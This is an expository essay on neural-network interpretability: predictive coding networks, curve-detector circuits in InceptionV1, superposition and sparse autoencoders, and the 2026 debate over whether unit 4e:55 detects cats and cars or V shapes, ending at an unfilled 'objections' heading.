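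With feedback, the second-layer features learned from faces also had longer curves and covered more of the image, whereas without it, some seemed to copy one particular person's face. Boutin and colleagues support this impression by measuring how often each element was active. The least-used second-layer element had an activation probability of 0.30% with feedback and 0.16% without.

These numbers fit the idea that feedback discourages features that memorise single images, which would make the features easier to name. They don't show that the features are more meaningful, since an element that is active more often may be responding to a general property such as "eye" or to several unrelated things.

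### Are the features and the decisions meaningful?

The first version of the SDPC paper, posted in 2019, was titled *Meaningful representations emerge from Sparse Deep Predictive Coding* and claimed that the model made both its features and its decisions meaningful. By October of that year, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2019) had retitled it to refer to contour integration, presented the network as a model of V1 and V2, and removed the claim about decisions from the abstract. They still wrote that the model "learns interpretable features", and the 2021 version keeps that claim. The 2021 abstract is more careful about feedback, crediting it with better "reconstruction" of blurred images where the October 2019 abstract had "disambiguation". Reconstruction is closer to what a similarity index measures.

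Boutin and colleagues based their claim about features on inspection, recognising eyes, noses and mouths in the projected pictures. An element whose picture looks like an eye might also respond to a coat button. The researchers measured the orientations of the first-layer filters, the activity around edges, the similarity of reconstructions and the frequency of activation, but none of these measures how well a label such as "eye" fits an element.

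They also did not test whether people can predict the units' responses. An experiment could show people the picture of a unit's feature and ask which of two new images activates that unit more. Running it on networks trained with and without feedback would show whether the more general features are also more predictable.

The case is stronger for the effect of a feature on the reconstruction. If all other activations are held fixed, removing an element subtracts exactly its projected picture, multiplied by its activation. Boutin and colleagues illustrate this by breaking down a face into the contributions of second-layer elements and an eye into first-layer edges. If the network can settle again after the removal, other elements may partly compensate, so the final effect would still have to be measured.

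The 2021 model has no class scores, so it makes no decisions to explain. Boutin and colleagues mention classification only as a possible future use. Their 2018 poster, *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding*, reports an error of 2.8% on handwritten digits using features that SDPC learned without labels. The other methods it lists had errors of 1.11% to 1.35%, including 1.15% for the three-layer sparse model of Sulam, Papyan and colleagues. Even a better score would not prove the 2019 claim without ablation tests on individual images.

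### Other predictive coding networks

In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, which preceded SDPC, Chalasani and Principe (2013) combined sparsity with predictions from higher layers. Their network processes video, so it can use both earlier frames and higher layers to predict a layer's current state. They also added pooling, which SDPC lacks, and found that the connections from higher layers made the model more robust to structured noise.

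Other models share the name but differ in what they predict and how they learn:

- Deep Hebbian predictive coding stacks more layers and, like SDPC, changes each weight using only locally available activity. Research on it has paid more attention to the higher layers, which most studies of predictive coding neglect in favour of low-level effects such as end-stopping.
- Spratling's recognition model does classify. It recognises handwritten digits, identifies faces and finds cars in street scenes, and it tolerates changes in position and size as well as partial occlusion. It would be a better place than SDPC to test whether recognisable features explain decisions.
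- PredNet, by Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, predicts the next frame of a video. It learns by ordinary backpropagation, the method that sends the output error back through all the layers, so it borrows the architecture of predictive coding more than its learning rule. The SDPC poster credits it as an inspiration for the inference algorithm.

#### Scaling up

For years, predictive coding networks worked only on small images, and their accuracy fell relative to backpropagation as they got deeper. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) used two new regularisers to train a network with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and came close to backpropagation's accuracy. It left ImageNet itself to future work. A thesis from the same year, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, has a chapter on μPC, a method for networks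 of more than 100 layers.

In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) then trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet images. Equilibrium propagation lets the network's activity settle more than once, nudging the output differently each time, and changes the weights according to the difference between the settled states. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses on 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues believe it is the first predictive coding network at this scale.

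The main results of all three works concern accuracy or depth, so they don't show whether predictive coding makes features easier to interpret. It may make little difference, because several predictive coding networks for classification were designed to approximate backpropagation locally, as Boutin and colleagues note. The closer the approximation, the more their features should resemble those of an ordinary classifier, including the ones that are hard to name. Besides using predictive coding, SDPC differs from an ordinary classifier in having a sparsity penalty and in learning to reconstruct images rather than label them. Either of these differences could account for its tidy features.

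A good test would be to label the units of Kerjan and colleagues' network and its backpropagation baseline with Network Dissection or a similar method, then compare how well the labels predict the units' responses to new images. If the two networks have the same architecture and training images, any clear difference would have to come from how they compute and learn. A third network with an added sparsity penalty would separate the effect of sparsity from that of predictive coding.

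## Can the way simple features combine into complex ones be read from the weights?

In SDPC, multiplying two dictionaries shows what a second-layer element adds to the image. This does not work in a classifier, because rectification comes between its layers. But the classifier's weights determine how strongly each unit excites or inhibits each unit in the next layer. Olah and colleagues argue that people can read these weights as a procedure once they know what the units at both ends respond to.

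Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares reading a network's weights to reading a program whose variables have lost their names. A large positive weight from unit 373 to unit 447 makes sense only if the reader knows, for example, that the first unit detects wheels and the second detects cars. Researchers therefore name the units first, often from their synthesised images, and then study the grids of weights between them. If they name a unit wrongly, they will misinterpret every weight attached to it.

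Olah and colleagues call a set of connected features, together with the weights between them, a circuit. *Zoom In* makes three claims, which they describe as speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
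3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

The second claim depends on the first. If the third were false, the other two could still hold, but researchers might have to start again with every new network.

### A car detector and a dog detector

One unit in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of InceptionV1, responds to cars. Olah and colleagues trace this response to units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window detector are positive at the top of the filter and negative at the bottom. The weights from the wheel detector have the opposite layout. Those from the car-body detector are positive, especially at the bottom.

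A simplified version with invented weights shows what this layout does:

| Earlier unit | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +1 | −1 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +1 |

An upright car, with windows at the top and the body and wheels at the bottom, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If we turn the car upside down and the three earlier units still recognise its parts, the score is −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which rectification changes to 0. If all the weights were +1, both cars would score 3. So the weights tell us something that a collection of car photographs might not, which is that the arrangement of the parts matters. They also lead to a prediction that could fail, since an upside-down car should barely activate the unit. (In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.)

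A longer circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored one detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units respond to both. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have learned to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Olah also reports that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is a good test because the prediction is specific. If the unit had simply detected fur, the network should have misclassified animals facing left as well.

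Many branches of InceptionV1 reduce their input to a few channels with a 1×1 convolution and then apply a larger filter. To read the weights across both steps, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets to get one grid for each pair of units. This simplification ignores the rectification between the two convolutions. Suppose a unit has a weight of −1 to a middle channel, which has a weight of −2 to a last unit. The product is +2, so the first unit seems to excite the last. But if the first unit's activation is 1 and nothing else activates the middle channel, that channel receives −1, which rectification turns into 0, and it passes nothing to the last unit.

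### Testing the curve detectors

The most thoroughly tested units are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an earlier layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these units partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the units from the pixels. The researchers wanted to show that the units respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies curves, that they respond to many kinds of curves and little else, and that together they cover every orientation.

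#### Synthesised images and photographs

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these units, 3b:379, show clocks. Images synthesised to activate the unit contained curves rather than clocks, even when the optimiser also had to make the images differ from one another. This makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, though the method could miss a weaker one.

To check the weaker responses, Cammarata sampled over 800 photographs evenly across the unit's range of activations. Without seeing their activations, he sorted the photographs by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The categories matched the activations well. The strongest responses reliably came from curves, and the most negative values before rectification came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

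This test could have exposed a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars. It did reveal a problem, which is that strong activations are so rare in ImageNet that most of the curves seem to be in images that barely activate the unit or don't activate it at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

They also weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs once in 100 images counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs ten times. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata had put in the other categories.

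Cammarata and colleagues think many of these images contain subtle curves that he missed. To look for them, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, then synthesised an image that excites the same combination of units. The resulting images contained curves. But the units with large weights into a curve detector are mostly simpler curve and line detectors, so images made from them would tend to look curved whether or not the original photographs contained curves. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been a better check.

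#### Drawn curves and corners

The radius and angle of curves in photographs aren't known, so researchers drew curves and varied both. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changing the colour, brightness or fill made little difference. A unit that relied on some texture or colour common in photographs of curves would not have responded this way.

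The team drew corners to test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. The units respond when either side of the corner lines up with the preferred curve, and more strongly when both roughly do. The responses grew as the team rounded the corners into arcs. Straight edges also produce a partial response within a narrow range of orientations. "Curve detector" is therefore a fair name, although the units also respond, less strongly, to corners and straight edges.

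The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature moved the units' activations by several standard deviations. So a person could correctly predict a unit's average response to a kind of curve and still be badly wrong about its response to a particular drawing.

Drawings can mislead too. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responded, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

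#### Turning the image

As a photograph rotates, the ten units respond in turn, each most strongly at its preferred orientation, with its response falling off smoothly on either side. Units that were alike only in their synthesised images could have failed this test.

However, tests with drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations that the curve detectors cover. Units that respond to curves at two orientations fill part of these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve detectors among the features of a sparse autoencoder.

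#### Connections before and after

The evidence so far concerns what the units do, and different computations could produce the same behavior. The weights add evidence about which computation the network uses. The full curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simple detector to each full one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, and the weights around it are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore responds most when the simple detector detects a piece of the curve at each point along the arc. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The next full detector in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

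Olah and colleagues found no strong connection that would have suggested a second trigger, such as one from a fur detector. They also found many small weights whose role they don't understand. One such weight has little effect, but 100 weights of 0.01 on units that are active together add as much as a single weight of 1.

The curve detectors feed into units that include detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and these units use the input in the expected way. If the curve detectors had fed mainly into units for fur or faces, the name "curve detector" would not have described their role in the network.

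### Writing the weights by hand

People can come up with an explanation for almost any pattern of weights, so the team tested theirs by trying to build curve detectors from it. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, writes in the Alignment Newsletter that the network had about 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original ones.

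The design has four stages. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and these two feed the full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape the next unit should detect. Most units are rotated copies of others, so one rule can set the weights of a whole family. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

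In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial curve detectors with the learned ones in InceptionV1 on drawn curves. The artificial detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations but, according to Shah, lacked their robustness to colour and texture. The explanation therefore accounted for the response to shape, but not for everything that makes the learned detectors work on photographs. The comparison also didn't measure how much of its accuracy InceptionV1 would keep if the artificial detectors replaced the learned ones.

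Philosophers of science use the term "recomposition" for rebuilding a mechanism from its parts. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the curve detectors as an example of explaining a network the way biologists explain an organism. Recomposition can expose an explanation that leaves out a necessary step, since the rebuilt version then fails. It is worse at exposing an explanation that works but differs from the original mechanism, because two procedures can give the same responses. The weights of InceptionV1 help here, since they show much the same arrangement as the rebuilt version.

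### How much of a network this covers

In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network. The curve detectors are also a favourable case, because people expected them to exist and their inputs are simple enough to draw. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises the concern that the approach might work only for intuitive features, and presents its less obvious units as a counterexample.

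Polysemantic units are a bigger obstacle. Olah and colleagues point out that if one unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which a reader can't consider separately.

The method is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They say, however, that they understood the basics at first glance, from synthesised images and photographs, and that this is usually possible for other families. That may be true of most units, but a first glance doesn't include the experiments that made the account of curve detectors convincing.

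### Do other networks contain the same circuits?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, as well as in InceptionV1. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on places instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence anecdotal. Correlated responses can't establish that two networks have learned the same feature, because a fur detector in one and a dog-body detector in the other would respond to many of the same photographs. The standard is higher for showing that two networks share a circuit, because the same weight structure has to connect matching features over several layers.

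The case for curve detectors is a little stronger because those in many networks, including some trained on places, are also excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Different networks might learn curve detectors simply because curves are useful, but this extra preference has no obvious use. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that it could be a side effect of how the circuit is built, in which case the networks may share part of that construction. The preference could also come from the training photographs, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim.

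*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) takes a unit in AlexNet that responds to concentric circles and prunes the network down to the weights needed for that unit's response to chosen images. The pruned circuits for drawn quarter-circles at different angles used distinct weights, while quarter-circles of different sizes at the same angle shared a circuit. This suggests that AlexNet builds its circle detector from curves at different orientations, as InceptionV1 does, though the result is for a single unit.

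Curve detectors also appear outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies them in vision transformers, using drawn curves of varying angle and curvature. For each angle, the test records only the highest activation over all image patches and curvatures. It can therefore show which orientations a feature prefers, but not whether the feature responds to most curves at a given angle or to just one.

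The approach may also reveal little in some networks. Olah mentions that some models trained to play Atari games largely seem not to learn features that track anything meaningful.

### Finding circuits automatically

Automated methods usually start from a behaviour and search for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces it. To test a candidate circuit, they fix all activations outside it, for example at zero or at their average values, and compare its output with that of the full network. This test normally uses a limited sample of images, so a circuit that passes might fail on a slightly different image.

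Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. For an image x, one version of their test requires

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed, ε limits how far the image may change, and δ is the largest difference allowed between the outputs of f_G and f_C. The method combines the circuit and the full network so that both receive the same input, then passes the combination to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. A second version keeps the image fixed and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values they could take across a region of inputs.

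The search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes the test. For n components, one pass takes about n tests. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed takes up to about n² tests, so a network with 1,000 components might need a million tests. In experiments on standard vision models from the verification literature, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits chosen by sampling, while their own circuits came with guarantees.

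Even a proof that a circuit matches the full network on every input doesn't show that it is the only explanation. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs it combines by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals x₂, so one component that copies x₂ reproduces it alone. Two other components compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, and combining them also gives x₂, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. These two circuits share no components, yet both match the full network on every input. The full network runs both, so choosing the smaller one as the explanation is a convention, though a sensible one.

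Automation also doesn't do the first half of Olah's task, which is to find out what each component detects. A certified circuit lists only the components and their connections.

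## Does a unit stand for one thing or for several?

Working out what a unit detects is hardest when it responds to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is 4e:55, a unit in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it as polysemantic because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors had misread the unit. He now thinks it detects a V shape.

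If most units stand for one thing, researchers can study them directly, but if most units mix unrelated things, researchers have to separate the mixtures before they can interpret the weights.

### Superposition

Suppose a layer has two units, but the network needs to keep track of cat faces, car fronts and keyboards. With one feature per unit, it would have to drop one of them. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks avoid this by giving features overlapping directions, so that a layer can store more features than it has units. In this example, the three directions could be 120 degrees apart:

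| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Keyboard | 0 | −1 |

To keep the example small, these units pass on negative values, unlike rectified units. The next layer can measure each feature by taking the inner product of the two activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. A cat face on its own gives (0.87 × 0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1 for "cat face" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which becomes 0. So when only one feature is present, the next layer recovers all three values perfectly.

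If an image contains both a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the next layer measures 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. If all three features are present, they cancel and the next layer measures 0 for each. This interference matters little if the features are sparse. If each one appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, about 3% of images contain at least one feature, and only about 1% of those contain more than one. If each feature appeared in half of all images instead, 57% of the images with any feature would contain more than one.

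Unit 2 alone can't distinguish cat faces from car fronts because it responds equally to both, but unit 1 responds differently to them. The pairing is arbitrary, since rotating all three directions by 120 degrees would pair cats with keyboards and work just as well.

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version in which two units represent five features. If the five directions are evenly spaced, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours, so when one feature is active alone, the features on either side also get a value of 0.31. The next layer would need a threshold to remove these false signals.

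#### Other reasons a unit can look mixed

Superposition is one of several possible explanations for polysemantic units. The observer may have missed a property that the images share, as with the unit that responded to dogs and to a spoon with a similar texture. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. A unit may also have learned one pattern first and then learned related ones. Cammarata lists all of these, along with poor tools, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi.

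The explanations lead to different predictions. Under superposition, other units in the layer should distinguish cats from cars, and some later unit should combine their outputs with this unit's. The pairings should also be arbitrary, so a network trained from a different random start should pair different things. If the unit detects a shared property instead, it should respond to images that have the property but contain neither a cat nor a car.

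### Sparse autoencoders on a convolutional layer

If a layer stores features in superposition, the units are the wrong place to look for them. A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions instead. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The first line, the encoder, computes each feature's activation. The second, the decoder, adds up the features' directions d, weighted by those activations, to rebuild the original activations. There are more features than units. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. Because of this second term, only a few features should be active at once. In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would find the directions for cat faces, car fronts and keyboards.

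This is close to sparse coding, except that the encoder has to find the code in a single step. Thresholding once left two overlapping elements active when only one was present. A trained encoder can partly avoid this because W need not match the decoder's directions. For example, with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an encoder with rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) gives 1 and 0 for the first direction and 0 and 1 for the second. With more features than units, the encoder can't separate every pair this cleanly.

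In a convolutional layer, each image position has its own list of activations. The autoencoder treats each list as a separate example and uses the same weights at every position. Running it across an image therefore produces a map for each feature, just as the layer produces a map for each unit. Researchers can then study a feature with the methods they use for units, such as finding the photographs that activate it most, synthesising images that activate it and testing it with drawn curves.

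### New features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained on 5 billion activations in total, including repeats. Most positions show things like background and produce only small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often.

The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as units. In mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated. That branch has 96 units, so an eightfold expansion gives 768 features.

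She judged features mainly from synthesised images and photographs. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, she divided each feature's range into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each.

#### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied left gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton tested her features on the same kind of drawn curves, with varying orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps. This is the strongest evidence in her paper because, with drawn curves, the test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of photographs.

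It would be stronger with a control for the larger number of features. Testing 768 random directions on the same curves would show how many of the gaps would be filled by chance.

#### Splitting mixed units

Gorton also found features that separated the different responses of a single unit. Olah and colleagues could not categorise unit 44 in the layer conv2d1, but the autoencoder split its response into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. In mixed3b, unit 376 detects boundaries but responds more strongly to those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appeared to separate a general boundary detector from one specific to fur.

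Gorton's most detailed example is unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve features rose.

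The penalty could have this effect because it favours a single feature for units that are active together, just as it favoured a combined element for stripes and savanna. Suppose a left curve activates unit 359 and unit A, while a right curve activates unit 359 and unit B. The penalty then favours one feature per curve, but only because units A and B already distinguish the curves. The result is therefore good evidence that the layer distinguishes the two curves, but it leaves open whether later units use the distinction.

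Gorton describes her paper as a very early report. She thinks her examples represent a more general trend but does not try to prove this systematically.

#### Features spread across branches

Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches because she expected each feature to be in the branch with the most suitable filter size. When she then trained one on all branches of mixed3b together, many features were spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in one branch, the 5×5. The most concentrated features tended to be curve detectors. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss features spread across several, although this doesn't invalidate the features it finds.

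*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The designer therefore chooses the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ. The paper gives examples of features spread over more than one layer and recommends automated interpretation as the next step, to cover more of the network.

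### Measuring whether a feature is one thing

Choosing examples by eye can't establish that autoencoder features are generally cleaner than units. One alternative is a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another:

score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

The sums cover all pairs of images, where aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j, computed with a second network. Suppose a unit's activations are 1 and 0.8 on two cats and 0.9 on a car. If the cats have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 each to the car, the unit scores 0.43. A feature with the same activations on the cats but none on the car scores 0.9.

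This score depends on which images the second network represents as similar. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, it would still score low with a network that groups images by object, because cats and cars are different objects, but it might score high with one that groups images by outline.

Researchers can also use concept annotations to score features the way Network Dissection scores units, but this approach has a similar limitation. If a collection has labels for cats and cars but none for V shapes, a perfect V detector would look like a poor detector of both cats and cars, so a high score is more informative than a low one.

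Both tests need random baselines. If a random direction has a 1% chance of matching some label well enough to pass, about one of 96 random directions will pass, and about eight of 768 will. An autoencoder with 768 features should therefore be compared with 768 random directions, not just with the 96 original units. A second useful baseline is an autoencoder trained on the activations of the same architecture with random weights. Edges in photographs can produce edge-like features even in a network with random weights, so only an improvement over this baseline can be credited to what the classifier learned.

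### Cammarata's new interpretation

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study a network's own units without first separating them into features. He describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. He is now at Goodfire, a start-up that studies how neural networks work.

#### The V shape and the car circuit

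Cammarata looked again at the grid of images for 4e:55 and asked what single thing they might show. He quickly concluded, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have a V-shaped outline.

The unit's responses to other images support this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These responses would be unexpected if the unit detected only cats and cars.

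Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which the car detector in mixed4c feeds several units that mainly respond to dogs. In 2020, he and Olah thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog units for later units to read. He now says nothing reads this combination. It was the only circuit of its kind they showed, and he knows of no other published example.

He instead describes the connections as ordinary generalisation and composition. He reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A unit that detects, say, any body facing left would need input from both car and dog detectors. If he is right, a car and a dog in the same pose should activate the same unit, and turning either one should reduce the response.

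The claim that nothing later in the network uses the combination is harder to test. In the two-unit example, a later unit could detect cats by weighting the two units 0.87 and 0.5. To find a similar unit in InceptionV1, researchers would look for one that responds to cars and whose weights match the pattern that cars produce across the dog units. But the signal could also pass through many small weights, which are easy to overlook.

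#### A redesigned network

Cammarata blames the messy final layers of InceptionV1 partly on architectural problems that made those layers "overflow". He says that later changes, introduced to help deep layers learn, also made the units more interpretable. He and his colleagues found almost no interpretable units in the original network's last layer. He reports that in his redesigned version, which has the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's units are easily interpretable and the rest of the network is broadly legible.

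Architecture can affect how readable units are, as batch normalisation did in AlexNet, but results for a redesigned network are not direct evidence about the original's units. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers. He followed the least legible units he could find and says that their responses were spreading to reasonable, related things.

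He also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Units in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate units for particular kinds. This is a useful test of superposition, under which we would expect smaller networks to have more units that mix unrelated concepts. The test works only if raters use the same standard for what counts as one concept at every size, rather than accepting "car" in a small network and "sports car" in a large one.

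The last layer may also be unusually easy to interpret. In the original InceptionV1 it has 1,024 units, about as many as there are ImageNet classes, and they feed directly into the class scores. Units there could seem to stand for one thing because many of them track individual classes. Broad interpretability in the middle layers would support Cammarata's argument more strongly, but he gives no comparable percentage for those layers.

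For language models, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activity) have one main job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that most units can be described concisely, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

#### Recursive generalization

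Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed units to what he calls recursive generalization. He compares a unit to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches as it grows. In one language model, a unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He traces the idea to part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which he co-wrote.

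In recursive generalization, each new response a unit gains is related to one it already has, although the first and last responses can have nothing obvious in common. This differs from superposition, where the network combines unrelated things in one unit because they rarely occur together.

This makes the idea flexible enough to fit almost any unit after the fact. For example, a cat's face resembles a fox's face, a fox's ears resemble flames, and flames go with campfires. A better test would follow the unit during training. If the idea is right, each new response should appear after the one it grew from, and researchers should be able to predict likely additions. Cammarata says he has watched units grow and found the pattern everywhere he looked. This is the right kind of evidence, but predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

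### Can "one thing" be stretched to fit?

When Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of units are easily interpretable, he doesn't name the raters, define "easily interpretable" or say whether anyone judged the units blind. So it is unclear how much of the change from "almost none" comes from the network and how much from better tools or a looser standard.

Others can check, because he has put the network online. They could show raters a mix of random directions and units from the original and redesigned networks, without revealing which is which. Two raters would describe each unit or direction independently, and a third would judge whether the descriptions agree. The random directions matter because they can look interpretable too.

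Whether a unit stands for one thing or several could depend on whether weak activations count. Suppose 1,000 photographs activate a unit, but only ten activate it to more than half its maximum. Those ten all show V shapes, and the other 990 show a mixture of things. If only activations above half the maximum count, the unit stands for one thing. If the top 10% count, 90 of the 100 photographs come from the mixture, so the unit stands for several.

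In a note on his language-model audit, Cammarata says the share of units with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what people regard as "one thing". He thinks counting weaker activations mostly adds related meanings rather than making a unit incomprehensible. He also says a single score isn't very important, and that he kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

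His earlier work shows how much weak activations can matter, since 45% of the output of curve detector 3b:379 came from images he had not classed as curves. A similar test of 4e:55 would sample photographs across the unit's whole range of activation and have people mark V shapes without knowing how strongly the unit responded.

"V shape" is a broad label. Rooftops, folded arms and the corners of books all contain a V, so almost any photograph that activates the unit will contain one somewhere. A useful description has to specify the V's angle, size and orientation before anyone looks at new images. It also has to account for the cat legs reported in 2020. Two legs can form an upside-down V, but the label becomes much weaker if any orientation counts.

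Press descriptions differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes 4e:55 as a detector of "pointy objects" that does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The lack of response to the shell fits that description well. But a dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only that description might have wrongly predicted a response to its face.

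#### The revision of 30 October

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay. According to Head Topics, he clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the feature they have in common. This is weaker than saying that the unit is not a cat and car detector. The possible descriptions lead to different predictions:

| Image | Detects only cats and cars | Detects only V shapes | Detects V shapes but prefers cats and cars |
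|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a V-shaped outline | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cat curled into a ball | Strong | Weak | Weak or moderate |
| V-shaped flame | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Plain drawn V | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

The reported response to flames counts against the description in the first column. To choose between the other two descriptions, researchers would need to compare the unit's response to flames with its response to cats and cars, and ideally also test drawn Vs and photographs in which only the outline changes. The V shape explains why cats and cars could share a unit, but if the unit responds more strongly to those objects than to other V shapes, calling it a V detector leaves out part of what it does.

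### The objections

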